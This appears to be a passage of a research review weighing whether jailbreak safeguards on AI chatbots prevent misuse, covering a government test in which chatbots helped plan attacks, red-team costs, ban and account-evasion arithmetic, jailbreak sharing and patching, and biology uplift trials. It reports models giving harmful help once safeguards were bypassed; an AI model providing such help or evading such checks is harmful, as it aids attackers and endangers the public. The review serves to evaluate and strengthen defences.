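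GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the plans largely viable. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that some responses contained errors, including inaccurate maps, and that the investigators did not test every instruction. The investigators assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience (MeriTalk, 2026). A less experienced person might not have noticed what was missing or wrong.

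OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated what ChatGPT contributed from what the investigators added. GAO pointed to further information in its methods description and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

Anthropic mainly objected that GAO's test had no baseline without AI and therefore couldn't measure uplift, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any advantage in speed was outside the scope of its investigation.

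This gap in the evidence is serious because GAO says that the information wasn't new, and that the chatbots' contribution was to turn it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The test supports the figure of hours, but not the comparison with weeks or months. For that, GAO would have needed similar investigators to prepare the same plans using only search engines and other ordinary sources, and to record how long they took.

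GAO also agreed with Anthropic that its tests were too few for statistical significance, reflected one moment in time, and couldn't be used to rank the chatbots. GAO tested each chatbot once and used two scenarios, so a difference between two results could come from the model, the topic or the investigator.

All four companies said their products had improved since the test. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers, but GAO's report contains no independent check of this. SpaceXAI said it moderates accounts differently by type, and that paid US accounts like those GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones, although an attacker could also pay for a subscription.

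One company sorted more than 300 of the prompts by outcome. About a third had received harmless answers, a third had been refused, and a third had received responses that steered the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO told FedScoop that the investigators still got what they were looking for. Someone with 12 hours can tolerate hundreds of useless replies if a few others contain what they need.

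The test also gave the companies a chance to notice suspicious behaviour over time. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't determine whether this was a safety measure or an error.

### Why the tests disagree

Changes in the models can explain only part of the difference between GAO's results and FAR.AI's. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), GAO tested Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, while FAR.AI's main comparison included newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, which, judging by their numbers, belong to the same generations as the Claude and ChatGPT models that GAO tested.

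The definition of success probably matters more. FAR.AI counted an attack as a universal jailbreak only if it worked on at least 54 of 72 explosives requests, so one that worked on 20 would have failed. But those 20 answers might have been more than enough for GAO's investigators, who needed material for only one plan and could fill gaps from other sources.

The attackers also worked differently. GAO's investigators could read each refusal and try something else, while FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script. The AI Security Institute's experts could also adapt, and had much more experience breaking safeguards than most people have. Their finding a universal jailbreak in every system they tested is therefore compatible with FAR.AI finding none on four models. The Institute's results date from December 2025, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so they can't show how long the same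 experts would take to jailbreak those two models.

GAO's grid scenario falls outside FAR.AI's five domains, unless the attacker uses explosives or hacking. Someone planning a physical attack on infrastructure might ask about maps, equipment and public places, as people with harmless purposes also do. Chatbots answer such questions every day, and a company that wanted to block the attacker's questions would have to infer the user's purpose from the rest of the conversation.

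For these reasons, nobody can place the Institute's seven hours, FAR.AI's $14,200 and GAO's 12 hours on a single scale. Taken separately, they support the conclusion that fixed attacks built from publicly known methods now rarely work across a whole category of dangerous requests on the best-defended models, whereas the copied prompts of early 2023 did. A person who keeps adapting can still get some harmful help from these models, and with enough expertise may find a universal jailbreak. On other leading models, an attacker with suitable tools could still find a universal jailbreak for less than $300 in July 2026.

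### Fraud and other common crimes

These tests focus on the subjects that companies protect most. Timm and colleagues chose biological weapons and hacking partly for this reason, arguing that a company with weak safeguards there probably has weak ones elsewhere. But a model that withstands every biology attack may still have little protection against requests for help with fraud or money laundering.

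The closest measurement comes from the AI Security Institute, which found that jailbreaking the same model took 10 minutes for non-biological misuse and five hours for biological misuse. The 10-minute figure isn't specific to fraud, but it suggests that little of the recent progress may apply outside biology. The Institute also found gaps within categories, where models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

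Part of the reason is that a classifier trained to recognise biological weapons will not detect a fake invoice. The Institute adds that a category with few harmless uses is easier to defend, because blocking it inconveniences fewer people. Very few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a fraudulent email can read like an ordinary one.

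For half of its collection of requests, FAR.AI wanted technical ones that would be harmful whatever reason the person gave, so it asked outside experts to look for any that someone could rephrase innocently. Even for chemicals and explosives, the experts sometimes disagreed about whether a request was clearly malicious. Many requests that would help with fraud or money laundering would not qualify, because the same information also has legitimate uses. An accountant, for example, may need to know how criminals hide money behind a chain of companies in order to detect it.

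## How can a barrier that can be broken still prevent harm?

Breaking the safeguards of the best-defended models now takes hours of skilled work. People who think this prevents harm argue that the extra effort makes some people give up and gives the developer more chances to catch the rest, so fewer people carry out the harm they planned. Researchers have measured the effort much better than they have measured these effects.

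### From effort to giving up

The effort needed to break a safeguard depends on how much help a person needs. Someone with several requests may have to start again at each one if their jailbreak is narrow, but a universal jailbreak requires most of the work only once. Jailbreaking a model for longer tasks can also take more time. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that the AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Claude Fable 5 within hours, and extended it within days to tasks the model carries out over many steps.

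Measuring how many would-be criminals give up is hard, because people rarely report the crimes they abandoned. Contests offer a rough substitute. In Anthropic's 2025 demonstration, only four of the 339 people who got past the first question got past all eight. The Decoder reported that participants sent about 300,000 messages before anyone passed all eight. But these people were trying to win a challenge, and someone with a grudge or money to gain might have kept going.

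Creo and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, studied more than 2 million real conversations from general chatbots and jailbreaking communities. Jailbreak attempts were not significantly more complex than normal conversations, and they did not become more complex over time, although the models' answers became less toxic. This suggests that most people did not respond to better safeguards by working harder, since that would probably have made their prompts more elaborate.

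This is consistent with most people giving up, but doesn't prove that they do. A person who disappears from the records may have lost interest or moved to another tool. A few experts would also barely affect an average over 2 million conversations, and toxic language is a poor measure of help with serious crimes.

### An invented example with 1,000 misusers

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model (all figures here are invented). When the safeguards block them, 600 give up after an hour, 300 give up within ten hours, and 100 never give up. A jailbreak takes seven hours to find, and half of the 300 quit before then. The safeguards therefore stop 600 + 150 = 750 people, or 75 percent of those who wanted to misuse the model.

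Some of those 750 will find another way, perhaps by copying a jailbreak that someone else found or by using a different tool. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found people on underground forums sharing instructions for running models without safeguards. If half of the 750 get help in one of these ways, the safeguards stop only 375 people and the reduction falls to 37.5 percent.

Both figures give every misuser equal weight. Suppose instead that the 100 most persistent people account for 90 percent of the expected harm, and the other 900 share the remaining 10 percent equally. Even if none of the 750 finds another way, the safeguards prevent only 750/900 of that 10 percent, or about 8 percent of the total harm. If half of them find another way, the safeguards prevent about 4 percent.

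The more realistic figure depends on the crime. If a thousand petty fraudsters would each steal a similar amount, cutting their number by 75 percent would cut losses by about 75 percent. For an attack that could kill thousands, nearly all the expected harm might come from a handful of people who would spend months on it.

The example also equates persistence with skill, but a determined novice might search for weeks without finding a jailbreak. If half of the 100 persistent people lacked the skill to find one and could not get one from anyone else, the safeguards would also prevent their 45 percent of the harm, bringing the total prevented to about 53 percent. Whether safeguards stop the most dangerous people may therefore depend less on those people's patience than on whether they can find or copy a jailbreak.

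### The chance of getting caught

A person who will never give up may still get banned. Suppose each attempt carries a 5 percent chance of a ban, and that a person needs 20 attempts to get what they want. The chance that one account survives all 20 is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so about 36 percent of accounts survive. A small chance of detection adds up when a person has to take it repeatedly, which makes monitoring more useful against long projects than against single questions.

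Opening new accounts undoes much of this. A person who makes 20 attempts is banned once on average, so one spare account is often enough. The table adds the risk of a ban to the invented example in which the persistent 100 cause 90 percent of the harm. It assumes that everyone who was not stopped by the seven hours a jailbreak takes needs 20 attempts, and that people give up only when they run out of accounts.

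| Accounts a person can open | Chance of completing 20 attempts | Share of harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | 74% | 33% |
| 3 | 92% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 8% |

If each person has only one account, bans prevent far more harm than the effort of jailbreaking does, because they also stop people who would never have quit. Most of that benefit disappears when each person has three accounts. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues therefore checks users' identities, so that a banned person can't easily return and risks attracting suspicion by trying.

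The 36 percent figure also holds only if everyone runs the same risk at every attempt. Suppose half of the misusers are clumsy and face a 10 percent risk each time, while the other half know how to avoid notice and face none. The average risk is still 5 percent, but about 56 percent of accounts now survive, and most of those belong to the skilled half. People may also learn from a ban what to avoid next time. But a developer that recognises a returning user by their payment details or habits can ban the new account sooner.

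### Turning effort into an estimate of harm

Clymer and colleagues tried to replace invented populations with a method that a developer could apply to a real model. They call it an uplift model, and it starts with a test of the safeguards:

1. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get answers. The developer records how long each of them takes and scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.
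3. The developer adds the cost of bans. Real bans would keep interrupting the test, so the system only tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods the team can't try.
4. The developer combines the results into E(r), the total time a person would have to spend evading safeguards to get r requests answered.

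The rest of the calculation needs six more inputs, none of which comes from testing the safeguards.

| Input | Meaning | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Expert judgement |
| D | Expected damage from a successful attempt | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How many misusers would invest each amount of time t | Expert judgement |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t without the AI model | Expert judgement |
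| p₁(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unprotected model | Expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities |
| Q | Requests a person would make per day to an unprotected model | Expert judgement and tests of the model's abilities |

As before, R₀ is the harm people would do without the AI model, and R₂ is the harm they would do with the protected one. The risk that the protected model adds is R₂ − R₀, where

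R₀ = a × D × ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

R₂ = a × D × ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

The integral takes each amount of time a person might invest, multiplies the chance of success by the share of people who would invest that much, and adds up the results. This gives the average chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the expected harm per year. (The paper prints p₁ in the first formula, evidently by mistake, since R₀ describes a world without the AI model.)

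Nobody can measure p₂, the chance of success with the protected model, directly. The developer gets it by shifting the curve for the unprotected model:

p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Without safeguards, making r requests takes r/Q days. With safeguards, a person reaches the same point E(r) days later, with the same chance of success. Some people will have given up by then, so the extra effort reduces expected harm.

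In another invented example, 20 people each year attempt a crime for which they need 100 answers. With an unprotected model, they could get the answers in 50 days and would then have a 10 percent chance of success. Without the model, they would have no chance. If 40 percent would persist for 50 days, the expected number of successes is 20 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.8 a year. Suppose safeguards add 25 days of work, and only 20 percent would persist for 75 days. The expected number falls to 0.4, so the safeguards prevent half the harm.

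But if one person finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours and it works on all 100 requests, the project takes about 51 days instead of 50. Hardly anyone would give up over one extra day. Safeguards can discourage people from long projects only if they keep causing delays, either because each jailbreak works on only one request, the developer fixes it, or the person loses their account.

### What the estimate depends on

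The numbers a and D don't affect (R₁ − R₂)/R₁, the share of harm that safeguards prevent, because both multiply every estimate of harm and so cancel out. They do affect how much harm remains, and therefore whether it is acceptable. If experts underestimate the number of attempts tenfold, they also underestimate the remaining harm tenfold.

The share prevented depends heavily on f(t), the estimate of how long people will persist. In the example above, if everyone who persisted for 50 days would also persist for 75, the safeguards would prevent nothing, even though they would be just as hard to break. Experts have little direct evidence about how long would-be mass murderers persist.

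Other assumptions simplify how people behave. The calculation assumes that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long misuse takes, so it leaves out people who stop because they fear arrest. It also holds the number of attempts constant, although a capable model might tempt people who would not otherwise have tried. Finally, it assumes that misusers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected model. This can make a protected model look safer than no model at all, because p₂ falls below p₀ if evasion takes long enough. In practice, a frustrated person could stop using the model and continue without it, so a developer using the method should set p₂ no lower than p₀.

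Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, and suggest compensating with cautious choices. For example, the red-teamers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and can answer the easiest requests first, which a real misuser often couldn't do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also recommends giving red-teamers extra advantages, since a real attacker might put in much more effort. It recommends keeping the red-teamers separate from the people who build the defences, so the two groups don't share blind spots.

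Extra caution can't fix the method's limits. The method covers only novices, so a developer must show separately that the AI model adds little to what skilled groups can do. It also works poorly for harms that take only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to react.

### Updating the estimate after release

Many more people can look for weaknesses after a model is released than during red-teaming before release, and they can share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing for as long as the model is available. The red team should search social media and black markets as misusers would, and the developer should buy jailbreaks that a novice could afford. Each discovery changes E(r), which changes the estimate of harm. If the estimate is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards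 or restrict access.

To check whether a month is short enough, the researchers simulated a sudden failure. In each run, misusers began their projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless. With example values and averaged over many runs, the expected harm per year took three months to exceed the limit, because a misuser's project takes a long time and a jailbreak speeds up only the part that remains.

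Real developers could have more or less time than the three months in this result. Clymer and colleagues call their method a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", describe the one-month deadline as arbitrary, and did not fit the simulation to a real AI model. They also assumed the jailbreak would not change how often people attempt misuse. A well-publicised jailbreak could attract new misusers, which would make the limit arrive sooner.

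### When someone publishes a jailbreak

Finding a jailbreak takes much more work than copying one. In the example with 1,000 misusers, the jailbreak took seven hours to find. If the person who found it posts it online and anyone can use it within ten minutes, even the 600 least patient people will get through. The reduction in misusers then falls from 75 percent to zero, although the safeguards have not changed.

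Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks on how easily others can obtain them. A public jailbreak gets the maximum score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero. CNAS proposes a similar measure called diffusion, which ranges from a jailbreak limited to a single sophisticated team to a prompt anyone can copy.

People shared early ChatGPT jailbreaks online. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded jailbreaks and others voted on whether they worked. The site listed the most popular ones first, so newcomers didn't have to test them. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 109 days to move from Discord to websites, apparently because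 its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, where developers might see it.

Posting a jailbreak widely helps more people use it but also alerts the developer, who can then block it. A jailbreak lasts longer if it stays within a small group, so safeguards may work better against the general public than against a small group that keeps its jailbreaks secret.

A published jailbreak also has to work on the model a person wants to use. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) tested 198 jailbreaks from online communities on nine commercial models and found that few carried over from one model to another. 0DIN, a company that collects jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because 0DIN lost access to the model before it finished testing. All three counts rely on 0DIN's own definition of a working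 jailbreak.

A jailbreak may get past only one layer of protection. When a researcher claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that getting past the model's refusals did not disable its separate classifiers. The company said that some of the answers the researcher published had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information. It also said that recent usage records, which only Anthropic could check, showed no sign that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content.

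### How fast developers can respond

A developer can limit the damage from a published jailbreak by blocking it before many people have used it. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 misusers, the jailbreak reaches another 5 percent of the 750 discouraged people each day. After ten days, half of them have it, and the reduction in misusers has fallen from 75 percent to 37.5 percent. If the developer blocks it after one day, only about 38 people have it, and the reduction is still 71 percent. Those 38 lose access after a day, which is too soon for any who needed weeks of help.

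A company that runs its AI model on its own computers can update the safeguards for every user at once, while makers of ordinary software often have to wait for users to install a repair. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), earlier research found that publishing a software flaw increases attacks in the short run, and so does releasing the repair. Attackers can study the repair to learn about the flaw while many users have yet to install it. AI developers lose their advantage with open-weight models, because they can't update copies that people have already downloaded.

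Experiments suggest that the update itself can be quick. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. A language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each, and the researchers used these to retrain the classifier that checks requests. The success rate of similar attacks fell more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions the classifier had not seen fell more than 15-fold. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly. The tests used GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, and did not include new attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

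Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month of a ten-month period in 2023 and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent. In a separate comparison, retraining the detector every week on its own past decisions lowered the share it missed from 4 to 0.3 percent, with no new labels from people. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually. If a detector fails to recognise a completely new kind of attack, it will label the attack harmless, and retraining on that label won't help it catch the attack later.

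Peng and colleagues warn that if a single answer can cause serious damage, even a fast fix comes too late. Fast patching works better when a misuser needs many answers over a long period, or when people test a jailbreak on something trivial, such as a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous. It also works better if most people who find jailbreaks are harmless and use methods similar to those of people who intend harm.

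The response to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 showed how this can work in practice. Anthropic released the model on June 9. Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for, and on June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. On June 30, Anthropic announced in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and access returned the next day.

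Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government during those 18 days, so they don't show exactly how long the repair took. The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and Anthropic says weaker models could find the same flaws. The new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one. The company has since promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Its draft scale allows a higher rating for a jailbreak that the company can't fix soon.

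A developer can't fix a jailbreak it doesn't know about. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have nowhere suitable to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted answers about a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some reports about weapons but require researchers to sign broad confidentiality agreements. Some researchers may respond by publishing their jailbreaks, and less scrupulous ones could sell them.

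Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has a professional interest in how companies treat outside testers. But he and Barton-Cooper also point out that outsiders can't see how quickly companies respond to jailbreaks, so they can't tell whether a published jailbreak typically works for a day or a month. This uncertainty affects every estimate in this section. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent organisation collect reports of jailbreaks, pass them to every affected company and publish how long each developer takes to fix them.

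## How much help does a person gain after getting past the safeguards?

Stopping a jailbreak prevents harm only if the model would have helped the person who used it. At best, safeguards make the model useless to a misuser, which lowers the harm from R₁, with an unprotected model, to R₀, with no model at all. The largest share of the total harm they can prevent is therefore

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁ = 1 − R₀/R₁

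If an unprotected model makes a harmful project 1.4 times as likely to succeed, perfect safeguards would prevent about 29 percent of the successes. If it makes success four times as likely, they would prevent 75 percent. Both figures assume that the same number of people try with or without safeguards.

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group of people internet access and another group internet access plus an AI model, then comparing how well they do. Most of these trials concern biology, and the results depend heavily on whether participants carry out an experiment or only answer questions about it.

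### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In summer 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial estimates how much help someone would get after bypassing those classifiers.

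Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but with so few people finishing in either group, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

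Partial progress is more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If that estimate is right, perfect safeguards would prevent about 30 percent of successes at such a task, but the interval is consistent with anything from none to 62 percent.

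Participants' experiences help explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. For the task of joining pieces of DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

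The AI Security Institute reports more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices with a language model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but they may also have been more determined. The Institute has published no figures for these studies. Hong and colleagues looked for a link between model use and success in the cell-growing task and did not find one.

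Hong's result could understate or overstate the real risk. The models are now more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. But participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real misuser, did not have to obtain materials.

A trial of this size also can't rule out rare successes, which matter if the harm would be severe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests an AI group of at least 100 people to detect a success rate of about 1 percent. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one success is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100).

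### Answering questions and writing plans

AI helps novices much more when the work is on paper or a screen. The AI Security Institute asked people without scientific training to write instructions for a laboratory procedure for producing viruses. Those with access to leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a similar effect among 57 novices, who spent up to 13 hours on a single problem. Their accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and over 17 percent with AI, a rise of about 3.4-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. If harm rose in the same proportion as accuracy, perfect safeguards would prevent about 70 percent of it.

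On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without it and 22.2 percent for experts using the internet. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a misuser with more practice might gain more.

One task shows how much uplift depends on the information people already have. The researchers gave both groups the scientific paper describing the method they needed. The AI group scored 53.4 percent and the internet group 58.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect the paper removed the need to search for the method, a step where a model might have helped.

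*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, run mostly at Amazon. The researchers asked 527 non-experts to write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used only public tools, some had an unreleased model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved AI.

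The researchers called uplift "material" only if the model raised the same score by a statistically significant amount, and by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising a plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the biological plans showed the least uplift. A model can miss this standard and still help people. In the chemical scenario, for example, the model improved the practical side of revised plans but not the science.

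Experts judged the model's instructions to be as good as an expert's in 19 to 69 percent of sampled cases, depending on the subject. But in three of the four subjects, novices' plans did not improve enough to count as a gain. A model can therefore explain a subject well without making a novice much better at planning an attack. The grades are predictions of how well the plans would work, because nobody carried them out.

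Earlier trials were much smaller, and Zhang and colleagues note that some had only 8 to 10 participants. According to Gupta and colleagues, the research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without models from summer 2023 and found no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to protect Claude Opus 4 more strictly. The shift from no detectable effect to a notable one may reflect better models, but the trials differed too much to show a reliable trend.

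Keeping AI away from the comparison group is also getting harder. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that search engines now include AI answers and that participants may use chatbots after hours. Either would make a test understate the uplift from AI. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on study devices, but four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally.

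### What a model can do alone

Many safety evaluations test a model without a human user. *ABC-Bench* (2026) found that every model it tested beat the median human participant on a set of computer-based biology tasks. This is evidence of what the models can do on their own, but a novice using them may ask the wrong questions or fail to notice a wrong answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore recommends testing people alone, the AI alone, and people using the AI. Comparing people with and without the AI measures uplift, and testing the AI alone shows whether people using it are simply copying its work.

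The AI Security Institute's published figures on hacking cover only models working alone. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9 percent of tasks suited to someone with less than a year of experience. By the third quarter of 2025, they completed about half. That year the Institute also tested the first model that could complete at least one task that normally requires more than ten years of experience. Models still did poorly on a simulated attack on a computer network, often completing the first stage but rarely the second or third.

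Novices and experts would gain different things from a model after getting past its safeguards. A novice who can't complete any of the easier tasks might complete half of them with the model's help, while a professional who could already do them all would only save time, though possibly a lot of it. The professional also knows what to do when the model gets stuck halfway through an attack. People skilled at working with models can also get more out of them. When the Institute's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model, its success rate rose by almost 10 percentage points.

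Models have become more capable since then, but OpenAI's critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, like the Institute's scores, doesn't measure how much a novice or an expert could do with the model. Measuring that would require a trial that gives novices and experts the same model without safeguards and compares their results with those of similar people who don't have the model.

### Fraud and money laundering

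The evidence on fraud and money laundering is much thinner, and none of the trials above tested either crime. One benchmark, AgentHarm, includes tasks such as writing deceptive emails. But *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that AgentHarm relies on a language model to judge whether an email is convincing. The model's judgment can't show whether a person would send money.

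Judging individual emails could also miss the main benefit to a fraudster, which is being able to send more of them. Suppose someone writes 20 personal messages a day and 1 percent of recipients pay. That is one victim every five days. If a model lets the same person send 200 equally convincing messages a day, there are two victims a day. A test of message quality would show no uplift, although the number of victims had risen tenfold. A useful trial would have to measure how many people were deceived per hour of the fraudster's work, without harming them.

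Money laundering is even harder to study, because a plan succeeds only if the money gets past a bank's checks, and a written explanation of how people hide money doesn't show whether the money would get through. So for both crimes, any estimate of the most that safeguards could prevent is close to a guess.

### The jailbreak tax

Most of these trials gave people a working model. Someone who has to use a jailbreak may get worse answers, because the jailbreak can interfere with the model's reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues named this loss the "jailbreak tax" and measured it as

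tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

The second accuracy counts only the questions that the jailbroken model agreed to answer, so refusals don't affect it.

Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so the researchers used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse harmless maths and biology questions, then used jailbreaks to get the answers anyway. They also reworded maths problems to mention things like bombs, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's ordinary safeguards would refuse them. To check that the new wording hadn't made the problems harder, they wrote matching versions about unicorns and other harmless subjects.

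Researchers tested eight kinds of jailbreak on five sets of questions. Some caused almost no loss of accuracy, while the worst lowered accuracy in maths by up to 92 percent. A model that normally solved 94 percent of the problems would then solve fewer than 8 percent. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest loss was 26 percent. Jailbreaks that got past refusals equally often could differ greatly in how much accuracy they lost, so a high success rate is weak evidence that the answers are useful.

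In that study, larger models did not lose less performance when jailbroken, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models do. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using harmless biology and science questions. The average loss was 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, but only 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different models and mostly different jailbreaks, but the newer result is the better guide for estimating today's risk.

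The average may still overstate how much jailbreaks degrade a model's answers for a skilled attacker. Most of the 28 jailbreaks could not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their effect on quality hardly matters. The most effective one, an automated attack, got 92 to 100 percent of a small set of harmful biology requests past the classifiers, depending on the model. It lowered the accuracy of Opus 4.6 by only about 2 percent. The AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks also reduced accuracy only slightly.

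Small losses in accuracy could still add up over a long project. If someone needs ten correct answers in a row and a jailbreak makes each one 7.7 percent less likely to be right, their chance of getting all ten falls by 55 percent. With a loss of 2 percent per answer, it falls by 18 percent. This assumes errors are independent and the person can't spot and correct them. In a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 on a task with many steps, a selection of jailbreaks lowered performance by 40 percent on average.

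Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks ruining a model's answers when arguing that the model is safe. They all work for Anthropic, which would benefit if jailbreaks did ruin its models' answers. However, they tested only one company's models and assumed that the loss in performance on harmless questions would be similar on harmful ones.

### The missing comparison

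To find out how much uplift safeguards remove, researchers would have to give similar people the same task in three conditions: with no model, with a protected model, and with an unprotected one. They could then calculate

share of uplift removed = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ − R₀)

using success rates in place of harm. None of the trials described here published results for all three conditions. This is the most important missing measurement, because without it researchers have to combine the difficulty of a jailbreak from one study with the uplift from another, as Clymer and colleagues' method does. The covert government test lacked even the condition with no model.

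Hong and colleagues switched the classifiers off for everyone in the AI group, so their study didn't test how well the classifiers work. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place and report that 89.6 percent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. They take this as evidence that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But the figure comes mainly from participants' written comments, so it would include anyone who was refused and didn't mention it. Only 11 percent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the first Anthropic model with layered defences against biological misuse. And since nobody used the same models without safeguards, the study can't show whether participants would have done better if the safeguards had been removed.

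Amazon's study comes closer. After finding material uplift in the radiological scenario, the company added examples of harmful requests to the model's training and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded their limits in a second test. They give no figures for that test, so readers can't tell whether the uplift disappeared or fell just below the limit. They also don't report whether participants in the second test tried to jailbreak the model.

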